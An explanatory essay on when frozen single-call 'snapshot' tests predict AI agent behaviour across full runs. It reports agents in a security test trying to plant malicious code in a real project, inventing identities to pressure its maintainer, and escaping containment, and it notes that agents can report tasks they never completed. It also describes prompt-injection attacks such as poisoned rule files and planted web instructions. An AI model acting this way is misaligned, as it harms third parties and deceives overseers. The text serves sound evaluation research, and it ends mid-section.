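# When single-call snapshots predict how AI agents behave over full runs, and when they fail

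## What a snapshot measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that another program calls repeatedly during one task. Each call gives the model a longer record of what the agent has done and seen so far. People use agents to write software, operate web browsers and answer customers, and they want to know beforehand how often an agent will do something harmful or wrong. The direct way to find out is to run the agent on whole tasks and watch what it does. Another way, which takes less computation, is to freeze the record at one decision point, ask the model for its next output, and treat that output as evidence about the whole task. How strong that evidence is depends on how the agent would have reached that point and what would have happened afterward.

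### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The program around the model combines standing instructions, tool descriptions and the programmer's message into a context, then sends it to the model. This is one call. The model returns a request to read a file. The program reads the file, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. The model returns an edit. The program applies it, records the change in the context and makes another call. The model now asks to run the tests. They fail with a new error message, which the program also adds to the context. The loop stops when the model replies to the programmer without requesting a tool.

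*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool requests. Codex sends the whole history with every call, so each context is repeated word for word at the start of the next one. The exception is compaction, which happens once the history passes a certain length. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

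The context contains everything the model receives, so a tester who saves the context of an agent's fortieth call can put the model back in exactly that position as often as needed. By that point, much of the context comes from the agent's earlier actions. If the agent made a bad edit on the fifth call, the context still contains that edit, the errors it caused, and whatever the agent wrote about them. A tester who writes the context by hand has to invent all of that, and probably won't think to imitate the effects of compaction.

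### Snapshots, mid-run starts and full runs

A snapshot is a context frozen at one decision point and used to test only the model's next output. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) gives an example with a coding assistant that reads rule files, which set out a project's conventions. An attacker inserts a line into one of these files telling the assistant to add a malicious package to any code it writes. The snapshot is the assistant's context with the poisoned file in place. The test checks whether the next output includes the package or a plan to add it, without running the code.

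In this kind of attack, called a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation explain in its *Technical Blog* (2025) that the attack can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material in one combined input. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

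Tests differ a good deal in what they count as the goal. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across planted instructions while carrying out a legitimate task. An attack there succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's task, whereas in the poisoned-file snapshot a single output containing a plan to add the package is enough. Both tests yield an "attack success rate", but there is no reason to expect the two numbers to agree.

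A full run is the agent's work on a task from the first instruction to the end, in an environment that responds to its actions. A mid-run start falls between a snapshot and a full run. It begins from a prepared state or a frozen prefix (the part of a recorded run that stays fixed), then lets the agent act for many steps. With the poisoned file, a mid-run start would let the assistant write the code, run the tests, and perhaps notice the odd package and remove it. In a full run, the assistant might never read that file.

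Freezing the context makes evaluation cheaper and easier to repeat. Xu (2026) notes in the survey *AI Agent Systems* that running agents is expensive because every tool request and every step in the environment adds to the cost. The expense matters most when the behaviour being tested is rare. To be 95% confident that a model does something less than once in a thousand times, a tester needs about 3,000 samples without a single occurrence. Sampling many continuations of the same prefix, called resampling, would take 3,000 calls, while 3,000 full runs would take several hundred times as many. The frozen context is also identical every time, whereas two full runs of the same task diverge because both the model's outputs and the tools' behaviour vary.

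A third reason to use snapshots, which has become more pressing this year, is that they can't cause harm outside the test, because the test ends before any program carries out the model's request. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing agents on a hacking exercise with open internet access when some of them began to act against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and made up several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) links this to other evaluations that had also reached real systems. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, and tests by Anthropic and Meta were accidentally connected to the internet.

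Freezing also makes it easier to compare models fairly. Two models that start the same task soon face different situations, and a difference in their behaviour may only reflect that. A snapshot puts every model in the same situation. Bazinska and colleagues list this as an advantage of their approach, and add that testers don't need to build a working imitation of a whole agent.

### Three factors in the chance of harm

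For an agent to do harm in a full run, it has to reach a risky state, take the bad step there, and carry the harm through. The chance of all this happening is a product:

chance of harm = P(reaches the risky state) × P(bad step, once there) × P(harm follows, after the bad step)

A snapshot measures the middle term. The tester has placed the model in the risky state, which sets the first term to 1, and the snapshot ends before the last term applies.

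Suppose agent A adds the malicious package in 40% of snapshots, but reads the poisoned file in only 10% of full runs and finishes the job in 25% of the cases where it starts. Its chance of harm per run is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1%. Agent B adds the package in only 10% of snapshots, but it reads every file in the project and always finishes what it starts, so its chance of harm is 10%. Ranking the agents by snapshot would make A look more dangerous, when B is ten times as likely to cause harm. The snapshot rates are valid measurements, but it would be a mistake to read them as forecasts for the full run. The error is also unlikely to be random, since a more capable agent will tend to reach more states and complete more of what it starts. Counts from real agents placed directly in front of an attack can be split in the same way.

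The last term can depend entirely on things outside the model. In the AISI incident, the agent took the bad step repeatedly. Its attempts failed because a human maintainer was suspicious and refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A snapshot taken just before the agent submitted its code would have overstated the damage but given a fair picture of the agent's conduct. Whether an evaluator should care about the damage or the conduct depends on the purpose of the evaluation. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow, and evaluators can't count on a vigilant maintainer next time.

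Even an agent's own report of how a run ended can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A test that scores only the model's output can't check whether the booking was made.

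The formula covers one risky state, but a run can lead to harm through several, so the total is roughly a sum of such products, one for each state. A set of snapshots covers only the states that somebody thought to include. AISI's staff write that the behaviour they found was more extensive and more severe than they had anticipated, so it's unlikely that anyone would have had a snapshot of it ready.

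### Repeated chances

A full run may also offer the same temptation many times. If the chance of a bad step is p on each call, and the calls are independent (what happens on one makes no difference to the others), then the chance of at least one bad step in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of a misstep on each call, and calls are independent, it has about a 63% chance of at least one misstep in a run of 1,000 calls. It would look nearly clean in a snapshot but misstep in most runs of that length. The same arithmetic applies to reliability. Anthropic's guide notes that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

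The 63% figure assumes that calls within a run are independent, which they rarely are. At an average rate of 0.1% over 1,000 calls, the expected number of bad steps is one per run, but the average doesn't determine how those steps are spread across runs. The share of runs with at least one bad step equals that expected number divided by the average number of bad steps in an affected run. So if affected runs average fifty bad steps, only 2% of runs are affected. With the same per-call average, the share can range from 0.1%, if one run in a thousand consists entirely of bad steps and the rest have none, to 100%, if every run has exactly one.

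The contexts in which the 0.1% was measured also matter. Suppose the tester resampled from clean contexts, in which nothing had gone wrong yet, and suppose one bad step makes the next more likely. The chance of at least one bad step is still 63%, because the first one always happens in a clean context. But the affected runs will contain far more bad steps than the measured rate suggests, because the snapshot didn't measure what happens after the first.

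Published figures show that repeated attacks can be far from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for one of Anthropic's models. A single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and a hundred attempts 63%. Independent attempts would have given 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred, so the formula is roughly right at ten and far off at a hundred. In the CAISI tests, 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, about what two independent attempts at 57% would achieve. The most likely explanation in both cases is that the average mixes attacks that nearly always work with others that nearly always fail, so further attempts add little. CAISI did find large differences between its five tasks. These results don't make the model safe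 against a patient attacker. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition with more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, in which attackers broke every model.

Those figures concern separate attempts, but the AISI incident offers limited evidence of clustering within runs. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Seventeen of them came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in nine of its 43 runs. If those 17 actions had been spread randomly across the 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Even separate runs influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The numbers are small, and where one "action" ends and the next begins is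 partly a matter of judgment, but they fit poorly with the assumption that each action occurs independently.

### Chosen states and reached states

The rate p probably varies with the agent's context, although we have treated it as constant so far. An evaluator picks the contexts for a test, often from a tidy recording of a person or another model at work. In a full run, the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. On this basis, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, distinguish systems that turn one input into one output from agents whose later actions depend on how the earlier ones turned out.

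Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, worked out the consequences well before language-model agents existed. For example, a program might learn to drive by copying a good driver who stays in the middle of the lane. Every example shows the road from that position, so the program steers well there. If it drifts towards the verge, where it has no examples, it steers worse and drifts further.

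*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Let ε be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured on the states the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Then the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why T is squared. A longer run has more steps at which the first mistake can happen, with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ at step t. It also has more steps that the mistake can affect, T − t + 1 of them if the learner never recovers.

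When ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 0.1%, a learner that never recovers from its first mistake is lost for an average of about 5 steps in a 100-step run and about 368 steps in a 1,000-step run. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

The bound requires only that the tester measures mistakes on the expert's states, that any departure from the expert's action counts as a mistake, and that the penalty for a single step is at most 1. It holds without any assumption about recovery, so it has to cover the case where the agent never recovers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, because on some problems the extra penalty does grow with the square of the number of steps. One of their examples, due to Kääriäinen,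 resembles a language model. A program predicts the next item in a sequence and errs at a rate ε of 0.1% when it receives the correct previous item each time. When it has to work from its own previous output, the expected number of errors in 1,000 items is about 284.

The bound holds for any learner with error rate ε on the expert's states, however it was trained, so it applies to today's agents even though they learn from much more than copying. It concerns what a score on somebody else's states can guarantee, and a snapshot built from a borrowed prefix (one that a person or another model wrote) gives such a score. An own-history prefix, which the tested model produced itself, avoids this particular problem.

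Growth with the square of the run length is a worst case, though, and in many tasks the extra cost grows more slowly. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound in which the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run if u is fixed. Here the tester must measure ε on the states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. u stays small when the expert could get back on course within a few steps. When a mistake can ruin everything that follows, u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again, even if the tester measured ε on the right states. A coding assistant that breaks a test sees the failure and can undo the edit, so its u is probably relatively small, whereas an agent that has paid money into the wrong account may be unable to reverse the payment.

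Applied to snapshots, the two conditions are that the frozen context matches one the agent would really meet, including its own earlier work and mistakes, and that a single output settles the outcome. An email that gives away a password does its damage as soon as it is sent, so a snapshot from a realistic context may be enough to test for it. A plan to insert malicious code into someone else's project must still be carried out over many more calls and get past a maintainer who reads the code.

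## A security benchmark built from frozen agent states

The poisoned rule file in the previous section comes from b3 (short for "backbone breaker benchmark"), the most developed attempt to test agents by snapshot alone. Bazinska and colleagues released b3 in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They use 30 "threat snapshots", each a frozen agent state together with an attack on it, to compare the models that agents run on. They also argue that snapshots are enough in principle, because any attack on an agent, however long, can be broken down into single calls. How much we can learn from b3 about full runs depends on how far that argument holds.

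### The agent as a function in a loop

Bazinska and colleagues write the agent loop in symbols, with the model as a function m from contexts to outputs. An input processor turns the user's request I into the first context, C₁ = f_in(I). At each step t the agent then computes

Oₜ = m(Cₜ)

Cₜ₊₁ = f_proc(Oₜ, Cₜ, t)

The processing function f_proc carries out any tool requests in the output and builds the next context. The loop ends when the stopping rule f_stop(Oₜ, t) returns 1. Another function then turns the final output into a reply.

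An attacker who controls part of a context can replace Cₜ with a poisoned version. A threat snapshot records what a tester needs to try this at one step. It includes a description of the agent, how the agent reached this state, the full clean context, the type of attack, and the attacker's aim. It also includes a function that inserts the attack text into the context and another that scores the model's output from 0 to 1.

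In b3's version of the rule-file attack, the poisoned file comes from a public repository, and the assistant is about to review a code change. The attacker wants the assistant to propose a fix containing code that would send the user's private settings to an outside server. The score depends on how much of that code appears in the proposed fix.

### Attacks and scores

The benchmark has ten applications, including a travel planner, a shopping agent and a legal assistant, each at three levels of defence. The first level has minimal security instructions. The second has stricter instructions and, where relevant, additional harmless material in the context. The third uses the minimal instructions but also has the same model act as a judge to catch attacks.

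The attacks came from an online game in which 947 players tried to break the applications. Each player faced one of seven models and saw a score after every attempt. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven best for each application and level, 210 in total. These had an average score of 0.56 across the models, compared with 0.18 for the attacks released to the public.

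Each tested model faces all 21 attacks collected for an application, at each of the three levels, five times over. That comes to 3,150 scored outputs per model. The vulnerability score is their average:

V(m, T) = (1/|T|) Σ (1/|Aᵢ|) Σ (1/N) Σ sₖ(a, i, ℓ)

Here T is the set of snapshots, and the outer sum runs over each pair of application i and level ℓ in T. The middle sum runs over the attacks a in Aᵢ, the set of attacks for application i. The inner sum runs over the N = 5 repeats, where sₖ is the score of the k-th repeat. A single output can earn a partial score, so a V of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of attacks succeed.

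### Reasoning, size and the stability of the ranking

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first for security among the 34 models. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th.

Reasoning, the text that some models write to work through a problem before they answer, mattered more. The researchers tested 13 models with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. Turning it on lowered the vulnerability score for all but two very small models. Lakera, the security company that built b3 with AISI, puts the average improvement at about 15% in an account based on an earlier set of 31 models.

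This finding conflicts with *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) less sharply than Bazinska and colleagues suggest when they write that it contradicts that paper. Zou's team ran a public competition with 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models, and they describe their evidence on reasoning as inconclusive. Reasoning brought a slight gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for OpenAI's o3-mini. Attackers in the competition could also adapt to each model, whereas b3 replays a fixed set of attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

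*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) provides more directly conflicting evidence. It reports that reasoning made Qwen-Flash easier to attack in nearly every setting, and suggests this is because reasoning helps a model carry out complex instructions, including an attacker's. If so, reasoning could make a model less likely to take the bad step but more likely to follow through when it does, and a snapshot would show only the improvement.

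The ranking stayed mostly the same when the researchers tripled the number of attacks or counted only the best attack on each snapshot. In a harder test, they built ten alternative snapshots and had a model adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the original (1 means the same order, and unrelated rankings average 0). When the model adapted the attacks back to the original applications, the correlation was only 0.57. The researchers conclude that the quality of the attacks matters more than the choice of snapshots.

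They also report that a correlation of 0.75 beats about 97% of random rankings and 0.57 beats about 90%. Those percentages are what ranking seven models would give. With 34 models, 0.57 would beat more than 99.9%, so this check probably covered only about seven. Correlations across so few models are unreliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, which became +0.02 when they extended the comparison to 18.

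### What follows from statelessness

Because a model keeps no memory between calls, Bazinska and colleagues infer that snapshots are a "complete atomic abstraction" of attacks on agents, including attacks that take many steps.

The model's possible outputs have the same probabilities in an exact snapshot as in the live run, provided the tester keeps the model and its settings the same, including any filters the provider adds. Even then, this is worth checking. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did so by repeating agent runs from an identical recorded state.

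But a run consists of more than outputs. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(run) = P(C₁) × P(O₁ | C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁, O₁) × P(O₂ | C₂) × …

Because the model is stateless, a snapshot estimate of how likely each output is in a given context also holds when that context comes up in a full run. Taking more snapshots won't measure how likely each new context is to come up, because that depends on tools, files, websites and other people.

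These context probabilities can matter a great deal. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent took up to five turns and met planted instructions at one of them. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the instructions came at the first turn and never at the fifth. The researchers distinguish runs in which the model read the instructions and ignored them from runs in which it finished before reaching them. A snapshot taken at the fifth turn would rule out finishing early, so it could give a much higher attack success rate than the full run.

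Contexts can vary for trivial reasons too. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* reports that changing a random seed changes what the agent sees in 35 of the 726 cases in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used.

The context also leaves out much of the environment. When an assistant is about to delete a folder, for example, its context may be identical whether or not a backup exists. The snapshot then gives the same result in both cases, although the deletion would do far more damage without a backup. In the formal definition, f_proc depends only on the output, the context and the step number, so it doesn't explicitly include the contents of a disk or a database. If these were added, a saved context would still be enough to repeat the call, but not to resume the run.

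Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a threat snapshot can show what a poisoned document does to the model, but not how likely a search system is to retrieve that document. They leave for future work how attacks spread beyond one step and interact with other software. They also didn't measure how useful the models are, so a model that refused every request would get an excellent score.

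### Does weakness in one step carry over?

b3 contains only attacks that work in a single step. Bazinska and colleagues justify this by saying that a model weak in one step will also be weak over many, "establishing a lower bound on system security". Taken literally, a lower bound on security would mean that the system is at least that secure, and no snapshot can promise that. The argument supports a lower bound on vulnerability, which is an upper bound on security.

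Even this holds only for the success rate of an attacker who can put the attack in front of the model at will and needs only one output. Such an attacker can always use the single-step attack, so having longer attacks available can't make their best option worse.

Some of b3's applications fit this description. In one, a user types an attack into the chat window of an AI cycling coach to make the coach reveal its confidential instructions. The attacker controls the input, and the leak is complete once the reply appears. The legal assistant is different because the attacker has to plant a document in a public court filing and wait for a lawyer's search to bring it up. The risk then also depends on how likely the document is to be retrieved and how likely the later steps are to succeed, so it may be far below the snapshot rate.

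*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and Lakera, provides a test of that last factor. It adopts the threat snapshot, but after inserting the attack it runs the rest of the workflow and scores the result at several points, whereas b3 stops at one output. This makes the test a mid-run start for attacks in documents. The framework skips retrieval and places the attack directly in the search results, because otherwise a failed attack could mean either that the model resisted it or that it never saw it.

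They applied this to an NVIDIA research assistant that summarises what its searches find, refines the summary and writes a report. They ran 21 attacks on each of 22 scenarios, five times each, for a total of 2,310 runs. Attacks hidden in search results averaged 0.38 after the first summary and 0.17 in the final report. Attacks in the user's own request hardly changed, rising from 0.42 to 0.44. A snapshot of the first summary would have given about the right score for attacks in the user's request, but more than double the final score for hidden ones.

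The likely reason is that each later stage rewrites the text around the user's topic, so planted material tends to drop out, while a harmful request from the user tends to remain because it is the topic. A model did much of the scoring and exactly matched human labels on only 77% of a sample, but its errors went in both directions, so they probably don't explain a fall of more than half. A bigger limitation is that this assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps. An agent that chooses its own next step might drop an attack sooner or pursue it further.

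Strength in a single step predicts behavior over a full run even less reliably than weakness does. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), models attacked one another for up to 15 rounds. The defending model met each attempt in a fresh session, so each round was in effect a snapshot, but the attacking model kept a memory of its earlier attempts. In the first round, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 0%, 0% and 1% of the time. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of contests. More attempts alone don't explain the rise. On three scenarios, attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without one won none of 36 with the same number of attempts. So a model can resist nearly every attack in one set and still fail in a single call once the attacker has learned from earlier replies.

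In the same experiments, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model also remembered the earlier rounds, presumably because it could see that someone was repeatedly trying to manipulate it. Snapshots of clean contexts would miss this protective effect of accumulated context.

Jain and colleagues also froze successful series of attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% on the others. b3's attacks are probably less tied to one model, because the researchers chose those with the best average across seven models. That makes them suitable for comparing models, but a low score may not rule out attacks tailored to one of them. Ghosh and colleagues, who include Bazinska, rightly describe a fixed set of attacks as "a cap on the security of the system", since testing with it gives only an upper bound on how secure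 the system is.

### Chains of snapshots

For attacks that need several steps, Bazinska and colleagues propose a chain of snapshots, one for each step. They give two examples but don't use chains in b3.

In their first example, a user leads a chatbot towards dangerous instructions over three messages, each going a little further than the last. The first two snapshots test whether the model goes along with a borderline request, and the last tests whether it produces the harmful content. The later snapshots must include the chatbot's earlier replies, and the researchers suggest writing the replies one would expect during a successful attack. These are borrowed prefixes, so a cautious model would be placed in a conversation where it had apparently already cooperated, which it might never have done. The researchers also mention using the model's own earlier outputs instead, which would avoid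 this problem.

They propose combining the steps by taking the lowest score in the chain. They call this a lower bound on the overall risk, because the chain covers only some of the ways the attack could succeed. For the chain itself, however, the lowest score is an upper bound, because three steps can't all succeed more often than the least likely one does. If each step succeeds half the time, given that the ones before it succeeded, the lowest score is 50%, but the whole chain succeeds in only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of attempts. Other routes to the same harm could raise the attacker's total chance above 12.5%, but not necessarily to 50%. Multiplying the steps gives a better estimate, provided that each snapshot accurately shows the context left by the previous step.

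In the other example, one agent searches the web and writes reports, and a second agent reads them and trades shares. An attacker plants text on a website to make the first agent put an attack in its report, and that attack makes the second agent place a buy order. Bazinska and colleagues assume that if the first agent can be made to insert one particular phrase, it will pass on any attack, but note that a more thorough test would try different attacks.

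The NVIDIA study suggests that this assumption matters. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make the research assistant copy the attack instructions from stage to stage, and none of the 105 runs succeeded. Attacks in several other scenarios, which only tried to get an unrelated phrase or link into the report, succeeded fairly easily. The study tested one assistant with one model, but it shows that two stages can each look vulnerable even when an attack fails to pass from one to the other.

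### No comparison with full runs

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between b3 scores and attack success in full runs. Bazinska and colleagues compare b3 with AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks, but only by features such as the kinds of attack they cover. They also plot b3 scores against an index of models' capability as agents, but that index doesn't measure attack success. Wang and colleagues tested whether one agent-safety benchmark could substitute for another, but b3 wasn't among the four they included.

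The available evidence is mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack success rates for the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. b3 doesn't include Opus 4.5, but it also ranks Anthropic's reasoning models as more secure than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

b3 and a benchmark that judges an agent's whole run can rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. With reasoning on, b3 gives GPT-5 a score of 0.28 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano 0.38, so the larger model looks safer. In the whole-run benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeed 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and only 8.4% against GPT-5 Nano. This could be because the smaller model often fails to finish what an attacker asks for, or because the benchmarks use different attacks and tasks. Two models are far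 too few to tell.

A correlation with AgentDojo would help, but it wouldn't settle how well b3 predicts long runs. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that AgentDojo tasks average three steps, and it classes two of the other benchmarks in b3's comparison, InjecAgent and ASB, as single-step. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and found that even those with planning or lasting memory are "still mostly attack snapshots". None of the 40 systematically measures how safety changes over a long interaction.

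## Computer-use agents placed directly in front of an attack

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen starting point with full runs of the same tasks. It tests computer-use agents, which look at screenshots of a desktop and operate it by mouse and keyboard. The test environment combines a virtual Ubuntu desktop with working copies of three web services: a file-sharing site, a forum like Reddit and a workplace chat. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to find out how to install a program and then install it. The page with the answer also contains planted instructions to do something harmful to the user's computer, such as deleting a file or sending a private one to the attacker. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, for example in a forum comment.

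Early on, the researchers noticed that GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the attack, so they couldn't tell whether it would resist the attack once it got there. They built a "decoupled" test, in which prepared actions open that page before the agent starts, and the agent then has up to ten steps. In the end-to-end test, the agent starts from the original task, has to find the page itself, and has up to 50 steps.

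The decoupled test starts the agent partway through a run. Unlike in a single-call snapshot, the agent makes several calls, its clicks and commands take effect, and a program then checks whether the damage happened. The test fixes in advance only the chance of reaching the risky state. Because the agent hasn't done any of the navigation itself, it has none of its own earlier steps in context when it reads the poisoned page.

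### The same 50 tasks tested both ways

Liao and colleagues compared the two settings on 50 tasks. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 100% of the tasks in the decoupled test and 50% end to end. For Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, the rates were 46% and 10%. Operator stops and asks the user when it detects a likely attack or is about to do something important, and the researchers counted an attack as blocked if one of these checks interrupted it. When they approved every check to imitate an inattentive user, the rates rose to 94% and 42%.

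The mid-run start therefore gave at least twice the end-to-end rate for every agent, but the researchers had picked the 50 tasks with the highest attack success across agents in the decoupled test. Over all 864 cases, the decoupled rates were lower, at 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.6% for Operator and 30.9% for Operator without checks. If the decoupled figures for the 50 tasks come from the same runs used to choose them, luck has inflated them too, because some tasks will have made the list after attacks succeeded more often than they would in new runs.

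A bigger problem is that the two settings probably counted success differently. In the decoupled test, the agent tried each task three times, and the attack counted as a success if it worked at least once. The end-to-end results list one outcome per task, most likely from a single run, though Liao and colleagues don't state the number.

We can estimate how much this matters, because they also report how often attacks on the full benchmark succeeded at least twice and all three times. The average of the three figures is the success rate of a single run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this is

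(42.9% + 32.5% + 21.6%) / 3 = 32.3%

or about three-quarters of the published 42.9%. For Operator without checks, the single-run rate is 57% of the published one, and for Operator with checks it is only 39%.

If the same proportions held for the 50 tasks, the decoupled rates for a single run would be about 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 54% for Operator without checks and 18% for Operator with them. The end-to-end rates were 50%, 42% and 10%. The difference in counting could therefore explain half of the gap for Claude and more than three-quarters for both versions of Operator. This probably overstates the effect of counting, since attacks on the riskiest tasks are likely to succeed more consistently than attacks on the rest. Even so, Claude's gap between 100% and 50% can't be attributed to the starting point alone.

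### Reaching, acting and finishing

Liao and colleagues inspected every end-to-end run by hand and recorded how it ended, which is enough to work out all three factors. An agent that failed to navigate to the injection didn't reach it. An agent that ignored the injection, or said it had detected an attack, reached it but didn't act on it. An agent that said it would follow the injected instruction and then failed acted on it but didn't finish.

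For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 of the 50 runs never reached the injection. Of the 35 that did, three ignored it and 32 acted on it. Seven of those 32 failed to finish and 25 succeeded. The product is

0.70 × 0.91 × 0.78 = 0.50

The same calculation for the other agents gives:

| Agent | Reached the injection | Acted on it | Finished | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without checks | 39 of 50 (78%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 42% |
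| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 (70%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 (78%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

These counts also allow a rough check of whether starting on the poisoned page changes what the agent does there. Among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's end-to-end runs that reached the injection, 25 of 35 (71%) ended in a successful attack, compared with the estimate above of 75% for a single decoupled run. For Operator, both figures are 54% without checks, and with checks they are 11% end-to-end and 18% decoupled. The estimates are too rough for me to put much weight on how closely the figures match, but there is little sign that skipping the navigation made these agents much easier to hijack.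 Starting mid-run mainly left out how often the agents failed to reach the injection.

Liao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two settings largely to limited capabilities, such as failing to find the page. That explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Operator with its checks on. Of Operator's 45 failed attacks, 33 ended in a check, six failed because the agent ignored the text, and six failed because it couldn't navigate or finish. Operator's checks don't fire every time, so an attacker with three tries does much better than one with a single try. This is probably why Operator's result depends so heavily on how the researchers counted.

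### How the gap changes with capability

A snapshot taken when the agent reads the planted text would measure the "acted on it" column. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that rate is 91%, 41 percentage points above its end-to-end rate. The gap shrinks to 29 points for Opus 4 and six for Opus 4.5, and disappears for Opus 4.6, because the newer agents nearly always find the page and finish what they start. When agents do both this reliably, a good measurement of the "acted on it" rate is also a good forecast of the full run, at least for tasks as short as these.

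Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate for completely different reasons. The older agent acted on the planted text almost every time it saw it, and was protected mainly by getting lost or failing partway. The newer one reached it in every run and finished every attack it began, but recognised the attack in half of the runs. An evaluator with only the two 50% figures would see no progress, when resistance had in fact improved a great deal. (With 50 tasks, a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%, so small differences between agents mean little.)

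Claude 3.7 Sonnet's frozen result was arguably a better warning about its successors than a forecast of its own full runs. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues gave 50% as the highest end-to-end attack success rate. Their updated version adds Opus 4.5, whose 83% is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached if it had navigated and finished perfectly. But greater capability doesn't necessarily make attacks more successful. Opus 4.6 detected 25 attacks, compared with three for Opus 4.5. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLang Lab, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 16.4% on RedTeamCUA for its new agent, down from 36.6% for an earlier Qwen model, while the new agent completed more of the users' tasks.

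Current models are still vulnerable to some attacks. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tested agents without added defences on an adapted version of the benchmark. Attacks in a shared PDF succeeded in 76% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 67% with GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 13% to 38% on the forum and the chat service. In the original tests, the chat service had been the most dangerous of the three. A tester who checked agents only at the place that was most dangerous in 2025 would therefore miss the PDF attacks, which now succeed most often.

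### Starting an attack without finishing it

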